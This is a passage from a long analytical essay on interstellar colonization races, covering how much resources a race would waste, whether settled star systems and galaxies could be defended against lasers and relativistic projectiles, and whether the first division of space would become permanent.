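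Dust is much thicker inside galaxies than between them. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that it might prevent launching to the whole universe directly from the Sun, and suggest using a few staging points outside the galaxy instead. That would add about one generation, still far short of the hundreds Hanson's argument requires.

Direct launches would make it easier for the founders' aims to survive, but the founders could still choose to race. Sandberg notes that the plan for direct launches was not optimized for speed, and that competition within a civilization might lead to different strategies. Speed helps colonists pre-empt their rivals even in a race with one generation, although a few generations are too few to breed colonists who care only about speed.

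Colonists might also agree not to race, or have an authority that stops them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies when this could happen. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. His examples of how this could happen again include a race into space that selects for reproduction above everything else.

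Assadi gives three conditions that could each prevent such a future in principle: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence.

A government could ban behaviour that wins races, but it would have to do so in time. Hanson thinks the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing quickly, a later and richer expedition can overrun anyone who breaks the rules. As growth slows, overtaking them gets harder, and eventually the fastest colonists are too far away to threaten or reward. By Hanson's earlier result, colonists who care only about the race would also wait for growth to slow before leaving, so they would have the least reason to go when the government's power over them was greatest.

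Assadi warns that a world government could last a million years and still cover only a tiny part of the future. But a front moving at 0.71c would cross the Milky Way in about 140,000 years, so a government that held together that long could decide how the whole galaxy was settled. Holding together would be difficult as its colonies spread thousands of light-years apart.

For coordination without a government, Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, they divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers did the monitoring and enforcement themselves. They could see at once if someone was in the wrong place, which colonies light-years apart could not do. An agreement among the stars would also need almost everyone to keep it, because in Hanson's model a single fast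 line can eventually take over the front. (Colonies that all ran faithful copies of the same mind might manage this without any monitoring.)

The third condition is less convincing for this kind of race. Assadi argues that people who can easily defend their territory can ignore their competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before ships could reach them. But Hanson also assumes that defence is easy, and the race still happens, because a colony that can hold its own star forever still loses the next empty star to whoever gets there first. Defence protects what colonists already have, so it most benefits those willing to race now and pursue their other aims later. Assadi considers this strategy but doubts that people would give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future.

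Assadi uses the three conditions to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. The minimum is the product of three chances: that there is no world government, that without one there is no strong coordination, and that without either defence has no strong advantage. If each chance were 50%, the minimum would be 12.5%. For a minimum of 1%, each would have to be about 22%. Assadi gives no estimates of his own. He wants to show that anyone who dismisses the possibility of an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

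The calculation also assumes that competition is certain to produce an evolutionary future if all three conditions fail. This is doubtful for interstellar settlement. If probes can reach distant galaxies directly, rivals could race without a government, an agreement or an advantage in defence, and still arrive with much the same aims they had when they left.

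## How much would a race waste?

Colonists who kept their original aims through a race could still waste many of the resources they had set out to get. Estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to most of the matter anyone could reach. They vary so much partly because colonists can waste resources in different ways: they can burn them as fuel, put them into standing defences, or use up stores of energy too early.

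The estimates also depend on what counts as a resource. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, added up the matter within reach of probes launched at 0.99c. Stars make up less than 1% of it, thin gas between the galaxies about 14%, and dark matter, which may never be usable, about 85%. They calculated that a typical star radiates less than 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. Racers powered by starlight would therefore use up almost none of the matter. To burn most of a star, they would need a way to turn matter directly into energy.

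### Probes that gather fuel in flight

The most pessimistic estimate comes from an online essay that tried to improve on Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, in which each probe sits idle until it reaches its galaxy. A better probe would collect matter on the way, build copies of itself in flight and reach the whole galaxy at once. If it left 10,000 years after an ordinary probe and travelled at the same speed, the ordinary probe's descendants could have spread at most 10,000 light-years before the later probe and its copies arrived. The later probe and its copies would therefore take most of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way.

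Gas and stars hardly move compared with the probe, so it must throw away much of what it collects to bring the rest up to its own speed. Even with a perfect engine that turns matter into light, a probe at 0.99c could keep only about 7% of the mass it collected. At 0.999c it could keep about 2%. The essay concludes that racers would burn a large share of the reachable resources, perhaps most, but leaves uncertain how much usable energy the exhaust would still contain.

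A reader objected that a probe flying straight at 0.99c would beat one that flew at 0.999c but kept making detours to collect matter for fuel, because the extra speed saves so little time. The author replied that stops could be rare enough to keep the average speed above 0.9c, and that probes would then compete to make the fewest stops.

This reply weakens the original argument, because a probe that rarely stops leaves most of the matter along its route alone. A probe that doesn't stop would cross a star the size of the Sun in about five seconds, which is too little time to dismantle it, so most of the damage would have to come from colonists who did stop.

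### Racing first and living well later

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, considered such colonists in 2012. He imagined two civilizations starting to expand at about the same time and place. The "Locusts" only want to expand as fast as possible, while the "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. If the Locusts always won, the universe would contain little of value, but an even split without waste would be half as good as the Eudaimonians getting everything.

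Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. They could race in the same way until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then use their resources for good lives. Any probe needs an enormous memory for navigation and engineering, so instructions about what to do afterwards might increase that memory by only a billionth. He guessed that this might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about four days behind, which is much less than the random delays from dust or uneven distances between stars. A handicap this small would matter only in an endless race, which the reachability horizon rules out.

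Both groups would still burn fuel. Shulman described how Locusts behind the front might turn a whole solar system into a many-stage rocket for a tiny chance of catching up. They might also dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send advice to the leaders. The Eudaimonians would do the same as long as they gained more than they used, but they would stop as the reachable universe filled up and less was left to win. Most of the volume lies far out, so they would settle much of their territory late in the race.

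Hanson commented that this plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another reader pointed out that the Eudaimonians also need to be able to defend what they have claimed without using up most of it.

Shulman's comparison is good evidence that the Eudaimonians would keep their share of the territory, but much weaker evidence about how much of that share they would burn as fuel during the race, because he did not estimate fuel use.

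### Why speed takes so little fuel

Sandberg did estimate it. Suppose a group wants to launch N probes, each of mass m, at a Lorentz factor γ. The energy needed is proportional to γ − 1. If usable mass has density ρ, the group must harvest everything within a radius of

r = (3Nm(γ − 1) / 4πρ)^(1/3).

Harvesting eight times the energy therefore takes only twice the radius, and at high speeds the radius grows as the cube root of γ. Sandberg tried γ = 10⁸, where the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would hit a probe hard enough to create new particles. The harvest radius there is 464 times as large as at γ = 2. Even if the launch at γ = 2 used up a whole solar system, the faster one would use up 100 million, or about a thousandth of the Milky Way.

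If the group turned the whole solar system, including the Sun, into probes and energy, it could send about 54,000 tonnes of probes at 0.96c to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. (Sandberg's report gives a tenth of this mass, apparently by mistake.) The fuel would then be negligible compared with what the group could win.

Without a race, colonists could use even less energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives 12.5 gigawatt-hours as the energy of a slow probe at 0.01c, which implies a mass of about ten kilograms. A square kilometre of sunlight near Earth supplies that much in about nine hours. Accelerating the same probe to γ = 2 takes 20,000 times as much energy, but that is still only the energy contained in ten kilograms of matter.

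Sandberg's result holds for a fixed number of probes, and he gives two situations in which a group might send far more. One is a trip so dangerous that most probes fail. If sending one large probe to every reachable star uses up one solar system, using up all 10²² star systems would send 10²² probes to each target. Launching that many would make sense only if the expected number of fatal collisions per probe were about 51. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate for the farthest galaxies implies about 3.4, or 34 with ten times as much dust. Colonists who wanted the resources would give up long before the fuel used as many resources as the targets contain, but Locusts might not.

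The other situation is a race between rivals at the speed limit, who send extra probes as lottery tickets.

### More speed or more tickets?

Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* (2026) started an online exchange that dealt with both speed and extra probes. Strategy-stealing is the idea that a group with good aims can do as well as its rivals by copying whatever works for them, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought a race would use up only a small fraction of resources, because a group could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed without using much. Dai answered that the energy needed rises without limit near the speed of light, so a group could always use more energy to arrive earlier.

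Another participant replied that each additional 9 in the speed brings a smaller benefit. Each one more than triples the energy a probe needs but saves only about a tenth as much time as the one before. At 0.9999999999c, a probe would finish a trip of 10 billion light-years one year behind a beam of light, ignoring the expansion of the universe. A rival that left at the same time could arrive at most a year earlier, however much energy it used.

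Sending a one-tonne payload at this speed to each of the 4.1 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate would use up only about half the mass of the Moon, assuming perfect rockets for braking. Dust would probably keep real probes much slower. A one-year lead also gains a group very little in a galaxy 100,000 light-years across. If two groups land in different places a year apart and spread at close to light speed, the border between them moves by about half a light-year.

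Dai accepted that speed eventually stops being worth the energy, but argued that rivals could spend their resources on more ships instead, including warships. He gave a toy model in which two players each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2, which is the same size. Each burns an amount c of what it owns, and they divide Galaxy 2 in proportion to what they burned. Player A ends up with

U = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B).

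As A burns more, its share of Galaxy 2 grows at the rate c_B/(c_A + c_B)². A stops when this rate falls to 1, because it then gains no more than it burns. Since the players are identical, c_A = c_B = 0.25. Each burns half of what it owns, and they still split Galaxy 2 evenly, as they would have if both had burned a hundredth as much. Together they lose a quarter of the two galaxies.

If the players went on to fight over a chain of 100 equal galaxies in this way, they would burn 49.5% of the total. But if Galaxy 2 were ten times as large as Galaxy 1, they would burn all of Galaxy 1 and lose only one-eleventh of the total, because they cannot burn a galaxy before they reach it. In the extreme case, founders who launch directly to the whole reachable universe might burn their entire solar system and hardly reduce what they win.

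So the loss depends mainly on how often colonists have to race again using the resources they have just captured. Dai suspected that direct launches might stop working beyond perhaps ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies. He also thought colonists might be able to convert a star into energy quickly, for example with small black holes. Every new colony would then have nearby targets and the energy to race for them. Greenblatt's view is more plausible if probes can cross most of the reachable universe in one flight, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

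The toy model also assumes that burning more resources always wins a larger share. If one probe can arrive safely and hold a star, sending a tenth probe adds nothing.

### Rivals who do not mind the waste

Both players in Dai's model would gain from an agreement to burn less. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, is fairly hopeful that better technology would make such agreements easier. He worries more about Locusts, who like burning resources and so have no reason to sign. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and the Eudaimonians could match that speed only by burning what they wanted to keep.

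Carlsmith says the size of this problem depends on the physics of colonization, on which he isn't an expert. The fuel estimates suggest that burning a galaxy would yield a gain of far less than 1% if probes already travel at close to light speed. The gain could be much larger if the probes are slow or if most of them fail on the way.

A reckless group can also gain by threatening to waste resources, without wasting any. In another of Dai's examples, A and B take turns deciding whether to press a button. Whoever presses it has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise both lose. If neither presses it, each has a 50% chance of winning. Both value their own victory at 3 and a double loss at 0, but A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's at 0.

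If A passes, B will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and waiting is worth only 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.2 from passing and 1.8 from pressing, but gets 2 by surrendering at once. So A surrenders, and B wins everything without either of them taking the risk. A race could waste almost nothing and still go badly for the group that cared more about avoiding waste.

### The cost of staying armed

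Racers use fuel once, but they have to maintain defences for as long as the threat lasts. A star system that spends 5% of its output on defence for 10 billion years uses up 500 million years' worth of output. The most that any launch in Armstrong and Sandberg's table uses is 11,400 years' worth.

*Against the Empire* (2008) argues that an arms race would make a civilization use its resources much less efficiently, because military spending diverts them from its real goals. Carlsmith points out that an arms race with Locusts would be especially hard to end, since they would be happy to keep building weapons.

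In the discussion of his talk, one commenter put the chance that space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it, at perhaps 80%. By that estimate, leaving Locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. This assumes that the future keeps either all of its value or none, although heavy defences could also use up a moderate share of a civilization's resources. The commenter added that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge an attack, so a civilization that wanted to be safe would have to build less efficient ones.

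### Using resources too early

By far the largest claimed loss comes from using energy too early. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. A computer can avoid most erasures, but it still needs some to correct errors. Sandberg and colleagues pointed out that the cosmic background radiation is cooling, from about 3 degrees above absolute zero now to about 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years. A joule saved until then could erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits.

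They called this strategy aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers. By their calculation, the mass of the Earth would power more computation after the wait than burning the whole observable universe would today. They expected the practical gain to be smaller. One natural point to stop waiting is when the universe has cooled to 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero, where quantum effects start to limit error correction more than heat does. Waiting until then would multiply the amount of computation by about 300 million.

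If a civilization can do more with its resources by waiting for the universe to cool, almost any amount of fuel burned in a race is a small loss compared with using the rest too soon. The background temperature halves roughly every 12 billion years, so a civilization that burned half its resources could make up the loss by waiting another 12 billion years. Sandberg therefore warned that early conflicts could cause enormous losses even if the fuel use did not. A group that expects someone to attack its stores has good reason to use them now. In the discussion of Shulman's comparison, a reply to one reader conceded that the need for defence might rule out plans that take trillions of years.

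Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, rejected the argument for waiting, objecting that waste heat doesn't have to go into the background radiation. At any temperature, erasing one bit of error uses one bit of *negentropy*, the difference between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could be. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can clear a computer's memory by moving the disorder into the cold body, until both bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on the two bodies, not on the date.

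In their model, waiting pays only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has run it down to a single temperature. It can then get work only from the difference between that matter and the colder sky. The number of bits it can erase is

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (x − 1 − ln x),

where C is the matter's heat capacity and x is its temperature divided by the sky's. The last factor is 0.31 when the matter is twice as hot as the sky, and 992 when it is 1,000 times as hot. Patience is therefore worth a lot in a universe that has already run down, which ours has not. Bennett and colleagues also left out several features of the real universe, and they were unsure whether waiting would pay even then.

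Their objection removes the main reason to think early use must be disastrous, but careless use would still be wasteful, because a civilization cannot recover heat or rocket exhaust that escapes into space. Computing faster also wastes more energy. In the most realistic models they know of, the energy lost to friction at each step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes, so computing twice as fast doubles the loss per step.

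Bennett and colleagues describe another reason for civilizations to race. In their model, a civilization can use even cold, inert matter to build insulated containers that trap some of the background radiation. As the sky outside cools, the trapped radiation becomes a new source of negentropy. A civilization therefore gains by taking control of as much matter as possible.

Dai suggested that dividing matter between rivals could itself be a loss. The amount of disorder a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass, so two rivals who combined their matter in one black hole could dispose of twice as much disorder as they could separately. Rivals would therefore gain from cooperating, but only if they were close enough to bring their matter together.

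The table shows the loss under each set of assumptions. The fuel figures assume that racers can turn matter entirely into energy.

| Kind of loss | Assumption | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | One group launches directly to 10²² stars | About one star system in 10²² |
| Fuel | Probes gather matter in flight at 0.99c | About 93% of what they gather |
| Fuel | Two rivals burn one galaxy to compete for another of equal size | 25% of the two galaxies |
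| Fuel | Two rivals compete for 100 equal galaxies in turn | 49.5% of the total |
| Defence | Every star system spends 5% of its output on defence | 5% for as long as the threat lasts |
| Defence | An 80% chance that defence is cheap, and total loss otherwise | 20% on average |
| Early use | All waste heat goes into the background radiation | All but one part in 10³⁰, at most |
| Early use | Waste heat can go into colder matter | Nothing from timing alone, but more if the work is hurried |

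## Can a settled star system or galaxy be taken by force?

How hard territory is to take affects both how much a power must spend on defence and how many powers survive. If settlers can hold whatever they reach first, no conqueror can reunite a civilization that has split. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle keep them indefinitely. If attackers usually win, arriving first gives only a temporary lead, and a divided civilization could still end up under one ruler.

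### War between two galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each held by a technologically mature civilization that can use most of its galaxy's energy. The two civilizations are about equally strong. Millidge, who notes that he is not a physicist, considers lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

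A laser gives no warning, because the first light to reach the defender is the attack. Millidge supposes that the attacker focuses beams from across Andromeda on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide, with a total power of 10³⁵ watts (the output of about 260 million Suns). Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would need about two milliseconds. Millidge gives 10 microseconds, which is about 200 times too short, but nobody on the planet could react in either time.

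His estimate of the equipment is a bigger mistake. He thinks the attacker would need transmitters thousands of kilometres across. A beam of wavelength λ spreads as it travels, and *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) gives the standard formula for the width of the spot at distance L:

s ≈ 1.22λL/D,

where D is the width of the transmitter. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, a 300-kilometre spot at Andromeda's distance needs a transmitter about 96 million kilometres wide, which is more than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge's own figure for telescopes points the same way. He says that seeing details one kilometre across in Andromeda would take a telescope 100 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance, and the same formula governs seeing and aiming.

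A telescope that wide can be made of scattered mirrors, but scattered transmitters would work badly as a weapon because most of their light would miss the central spot. However, a solid array 96 million kilometres wide would have only about a sixth of the area of a full Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, so a civilization with billions of swarms might be able to build one.

The attacker could also use a wider beam, which is easier to aim. Transmitters 1,000 kilometres across would spread the beam over 29 million kilometres, and at 10³⁵ watts it would still destroy the Earth in a little over three hours. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. To hit a 300-kilometre spot after those five million years, the attacker would need to know the target's velocity to within two billionths of a metre per second.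 With the wider beam, it would need to know the velocity only to within a fifth of a millimetre per second.

Planets and stars move predictably enough that an attacker might be able to hit them, so defenders are safest living elsewhere. Millidge suggests taking the hydrogen out of stars and storing it in billions of mobile habitats, which would use it as fusion fuel. The habitats would be hard to attack because there would be so many of them and they would change course at random.

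Very small changes of course would help a habitat avoid the beam. If it changed its velocity by 10 metres per second, then after five million years it could be anywhere within about 10,000 Earth–Sun distances of where the attacker expected it (ignoring gravity). The 10³⁵-watt beam would take about 54 days to sweep that area with enough energy to vaporize a metre of iron. Doing this for a billion habitats would take about 150 million years.

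Millidge also suggests hiding important equipment behind a black hole. An unsigned online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that a black hole bends passing light inwards and can focus it on whatever is behind it. This bending is standard physics, and it makes black holes poor shields, because an attacker who knew the hole's mass could aim slightly to one side of it and still hit the equipment.

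Black holes would also make poor weapons at this range. Some produce narrow jets of matter and radiation, but a jet one degree wide would be about 44,000 light-years across by the time it reached the Milky Way from Andromeda. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calculates that even a jet carrying 10³⁷ watts would then deliver less than a ten-millionth as much energy per square metre as sunlight does at Earth.

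### Projectiles and fleets

Mobile habitats are much more vulnerable to projectiles that can steer. Millidge expects a projectile to map the defender's galaxy during its last 10,000 to 100,000 years of flight, choose a target and follow it until it hits. A large projectile could also break up near its destination into a swarm of small ones. At 0.9c, each kilogram carries the energy of 28 megatons of TNT, so an asteroid about 11 kilometres across would have enough energy to blow the Earth apart.

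Projectiles arrive later than the light from their launch, which at 0.9c gives the defender up to 278,000 years of warning. A defender who missed the launch might still notice the projectiles later. By Sandberg's formula for heating by thin gas, the flat front of a projectile at 0.9c would reach about 1,060 kelvin inside a galaxy, hot enough to glow red. Between galaxies, where the gas is much thinner, it would stay at about 21 kelvin and could be very hard to see until it had almost arrived. Millidge expects the defender to build telescopes and outposts far outside the galaxy and to spread dust along the likely routes. He thinks detection would favour the defender but does not consider this guaranteed.

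Once the defender has found a projectile, it only needs to push the projectile off course. Lasers could boil away part of the surface, which would blind the sensors and give the projectile a sideways push. According to the online critique, this takes more than a nudge, because moving a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course during its last light-hour would need about 10²⁰ joules. But that is less than a millionth of the energy the projectile carries at 0.9c, so the objection supports Millidge.

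The critique's figure is too low for a defender without outposts. Light from a projectile one light-hour away takes an hour to arrive, and by then the projectile is less than seven minutes away. If the defender fired at once, the beam would meet it about three minutes later, leaving three and a half minutes for it to drift off course, so the push would have to be about 19 times as strong. Even so, the defender would use only about a sixty-thousandth of the energy that the attacker put into the projectile. The attacker's best response is to send so many fragments and decoys that the defender can't track them all, and nobody has worked out which side would then win.

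Invasion is harder because the ships have to stop. They must carry fuel for braking, and their exhaust points toward the defenders, which makes surprise difficult. Millidge thinks a large fleet might brake for thousands of years in full view. Magnetic sails would save the fuel, but the drag on them would also give off radiation. Any invaders that survived would have to build an industry from nothing in a galaxy that the defender had occupied for millions of years.

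Millidge therefore expects an attacker to send ships last. It would launch the projectiles about 278,000 years before firing the lasers, so that both arrived together. It would keep sending both for millions of years before small self-copying probes tried to settle in the ruins. The attacker would wait five million years to see the result of its first shot. He concludes that a prepared defender would use far fewer resources than the attacker and almost certainly survive.

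Millidge's defender has to keep its people and computers apart, which slows their work together. It has to spread them out before any attack, because lasers give no warning and an array built for peaceful power transmission looks much like a weapon.

In a 2026 video for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presented and extended Millidge's argument. He expects the universe to become a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them by staying at home than by invading its neighbours. Most of the universe's resources would then go to whoever did best in a settlement phase lasting a few million years. This conclusion depends on each galaxy having a single owner that is willing to live in a fog of habitats. Wiblin also repeats the mistake about microseconds, but it doesn't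 affect his conclusion.

### War between neighbouring stars

A civilization that splits up while settling its own galaxy would fight over much shorter distances. The table shows how this changes the problem.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's aiming information when the beam arrives | Transmitter needed for a 300 km spot | Longest warning of a projectile at 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 light-years | 8.5 years | 160 km | 6 months |
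| 10 light-years | 20 years | 380 km | 13 months |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | 3,800 km | 11 years |
| 100,000 light-years | 200,000 years | 3.8 million km | 11,000 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 96 million km | 278,000 years |

The energy needed to search for a moving target rises with the square of the distance. If a habitat changes its velocity by 10 metres per second, an attacker 10 light-years away could sweep every place it might have reached with about five hours of one star's energy output. An attacker in Andromeda would need 39 million years of that output. If the habitat changed its velocity by a kilometre per second instead, the attacker 10 light-years away would need about six years of output.

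A Dyson swarm is much more vulnerable because it has to stay near its star. Vaporizing a swarm made from half of Mercury would take about 10³⁰ joules, or roughly an hour of the Sun's output. Mirrors that reflected 99% of the light might last four days. At 10 light-years, even a transmitter 115 metres wide produces a spot only a million kilometres across, so an attacker could use many small transmitters and sweep their spots over the whole swarm. Two neighbours with equal swarms could therefore each destroy the other's swarm in hours or days, although the swarms took decades to build.

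Jordan Stone still expects the defender to have an advantage once both sides have Dyson swarms. He guesses about 5 to 1, perhaps as high as 20 to 1. At 5 to 1, a defender could use a fifth of its swarm to hold off a neighbour attacking with an entire swarm. Millidge thinks defence has only "a small advantage" at this scale. Ćirković, in his reply to Torres, expected the defender's advantage to be orders of magnitude.

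Stone argues that a cloud of debris around the star would absorb the first shots and warn the defender. The debris would give warning of projectiles, but not of the start of a laser attack, because the flash from the debris would travel inwards at the same speed as the beam. He also argues that rebuilding would take fewer resources than attacking across interstellar distances, but this is hard to reconcile with how quickly a concentrated beam could destroy a swarm.

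His other arguments are stronger. An attacker 10 light-years away fires without knowing what defences the target will have when the beam arrives, and waits 20 years to see what it hit. The attacker also has to capture and hold the system. Survivors hidden outside it could return and turn the wreckage into a new swarm, unless the attacker's ships got there first. Ships that left at the same time as the beam and travelled at 0.9c would arrive 13 months after it.

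So a surprise attack might ruin a neighbour without conquering it, which makes retaliation important. According to Nautilus, Cockell has suggested that mutually assured destruction could keep the peace between planets. Branwen (2009) was much more pessimistic in *Colder wars*, arguing that settlements in space are open to surprise attack from every direction, and that a victim could not strike back and might never learn who attacked it.

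His argument is convincing for settlements on planets and for projectiles that approach by a roundabout route. It is weaker for a laser attack, which reveals the direction it came from. Millidge's defender would also keep reserve weapons, cold and switched off, on obscure orbits where the attacker probably couldn't find them all.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg said that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. Everything in Earth orbit is close together and easy to hit, so attackers have an advantage. Spreading out through a solar system makes people safer, but better interstellar travel might make whole systems easy to reach. Conflicts across a galaxy, however, could take too long to organize.

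### The first twenty years

Stone makes an exception for newly settled systems. A group that has just arrived has no swarm and no debris field, and it probably has only a few years' lead over the next group. He expects fights between spacecraft at this stage to strongly favour the attacker. This stage might last about 20 years, until the settlers can build a basic swarm.

This is a problem for any model in which the first to arrive keeps the star. In Sandberg's race, a slightly richer group might reach a nearby star only a few months before its rival. If Stone is right about the 20 years, a few months is far too short to prepare a defence, and the two groups would end up fighting over the star. The same difference in wealth gives a lead of thousands of years at another galaxy, so arriving first would secure distant galaxies much better than nearby stars.

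A defensive advantage also protects a star system only against attackers below a certain size. At the density of stars that Sandberg assumed, a power that held every star within 11 light-years would have about 22 of them. Even against a 20-to-1 defensive advantage, that power could in principle overwhelm a single neighbour. It would first have to persuade all 22 systems to commit all their resources to a fight on another system's border, and the neighbour might have allies. If it won, it would have to govern the captured system across the same delay that makes revolts hard to stop.

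### Would conquest pay?

Millidge argues that a war between galaxies would be irrational because the attacker would probably use more resources than it gained. This doesn't follow from defence taking fewer resources than attack. Suppose five star systems use their entire output for 1,000 years to capture a star like the Sun, which has about five billion years left. They use 5,000 years of one star's output, a millionth of what they gain. Even if Andromeda used its entire output for ten million years to capture an equal galaxy, it would use only 0.2% of what that galaxy produces in five billion years. So Millidge's conclusion holds only if the attack is likely to fail, the war lasts for billions of years, or there is little left to capture.

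Sandberg treats claims as safe because the defender can leave an invader little to capture. A civilization that can convert matter into energy could burn its resources rather than surrender them, and the invader would lose whatever it had spent on the invasion. If the threat is believable, nobody who wants the resources has a reason to attack, even when the defender is much weaker.

However, burning a star might be too slow. A star as heavy as the Sun can give off at most about 1.3 × 10³¹ watts before the pressure of its own light blows it apart, and at that rate it would take more than 400 million years to turn the whole star into light. A defender with 13 months' warning could only blow the star apart, leaving most of the gas for the invader to collect, or drop the star into a black hole if there was one nearby. Fuel already stored in habitats would be much easier to destroy, so the threat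 works better for a civilization that has taken its stars apart than for one that still lives around them.

The threat may also stop being believable if the invader offers terms. A defender who is about to lose everything gives up nothing by burning it, but one who could keep a tenth by surrendering would lose that tenth. The defender might also prefer the invader's plans for the star to leaving it unused. An automatic device could make the threat believable again, but like Tegmark's guards, it might act on a false alarm.

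### Attackers who want something else

Sandberg's argument excludes attackers who might be pleased to see the resources destroyed. In the interview, he gives the example of a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and believes its neighbours are causing it. This civilization would want to take away their resources even if it gained none, so carrying out a scorched-earth threat would give it an easy victory.

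A hostile civilization might also keep up a siege indefinitely. Millidge thinks this is possible but unlikely, because the attacker would use a small but significant part of its energy and gain nothing material. The defender would survive, though it could never again safely build anything large around a star. Wiblin suggests that an attacker who objected to something its neighbours were doing might get them to stop with less effort by negotiating or trading.

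Unequal opponents are another exception. Millidge assumes that the galaxies are evenly matched to within a factor of ten. An attacker with 1,000 galaxies, all as far away as Andromeda, could search for those billion habitats in 150,000 years instead of 150 million. Real galaxies are more spread out, and one ten times as far away would need 100 times as much energy for the same search, so a large empire would gain less than its size suggests.

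A young civilization that still lives on planets might not survive even one shot. Millidge and Wiblin both point out that humanity is such a civilization, and that the Earth's survival is some evidence against hostile civilizations nearby. But it is mostly evidence against attackers who would destroy any planet with life on it. Light from the first cities has travelled only several thousand light-years, and anyone watching from Andromeda sees the Earth as it was 2.5 million years ago. The lack of an attack so far is therefore very weak evidence against distant civilizations that would attack only a technological rival.

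Infiltration might be a better way to attack a prepared galaxy. Braking reveals a large fleet, but a probe carrying a 30-gram replicator needs about 17 million times less fuel than one carrying 500 tonnes with the same engine. Sandberg's calculations also allow for payloads of less than a microgram.

Attackers could launch 100 billion of Armstrong and Sandberg's small fusion probes, roughly one for each star in the Milky Way, with less than three days of the Sun's energy output. If the defender caught all but one in a billion, 100 would get through. Each of those could grow as fast as the machines in the Mercury scheme, so the defender would have to check every asteroid and moon at least once every few decades. Empty systems would be the most dangerous, because nobody nearby would notice a probe growing there. From a base inside the galaxy, the attackers could aim their lasers using information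 hundreds or thousands of years old instead of millions.

Millidge thinks a defender could watch a whole galaxy this closely fairly easily in peacetime, but would struggle to keep the network working under bombardment. If he is right, probes that arrive before the war starts would probably fail, and infiltration would help finish off a weakened defender rather than replace the bombardment.

Finally, there may be weapons that destroy resources for everyone. The one physicists discuss most is *vacuum decay*. Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if a small region fell into a lower one, the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether a civilization could set this off, but mobile habitats and telescopes would be useless against it because it would arrive with almost no warning.

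Vacuum decay would destroy a galaxy, so it could not be used to conquer one, but a group could threaten to cause it unless its neighbours surrendered. Sandberg considers vacuum decay "only a local problem" on the largest scales, because it could never reach anything beyond the reachability horizon. The threat would therefore be most believable from a group that already had settlements beyond that horizon.

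## Does the division of power become permanent once settlement fronts separate?

If settled territory is hard to take, the first settlers' division of space might last as long as there is anything left to divide. The full argument has four premises:

- A settlement front that starts later cannot overtake one that started earlier.
- Nobody can seize territory that someone else has settled.
- Powers do not merge, sell their territory or give it away.
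- Each power stays united.

If all four hold, the powers that leave home will still exist at the end, each with the share it won in the race.

The philosopher William MacAskill defends a more modest version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their owners could in principle keep them indefinitely. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups with the most power when settlement began would control almost everything from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Ownership could then change only through death, inheritance, trade or gifts, and MacAskill expects the final allocation to depend heavily on the first one.

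MacAskill's version therefore holds even if the powers trade a lot. If two powers start with 60% and 40% of the stars and trade at fair prices, each will end up with different stars but roughly the same share of the wealth. But gifts could change the shares completely, and a merger would turn two powers into one. He claims that early events have a large and lasting influence on the result, which is weaker than claiming that the number of powers can never change.

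### Many into one, and one into many

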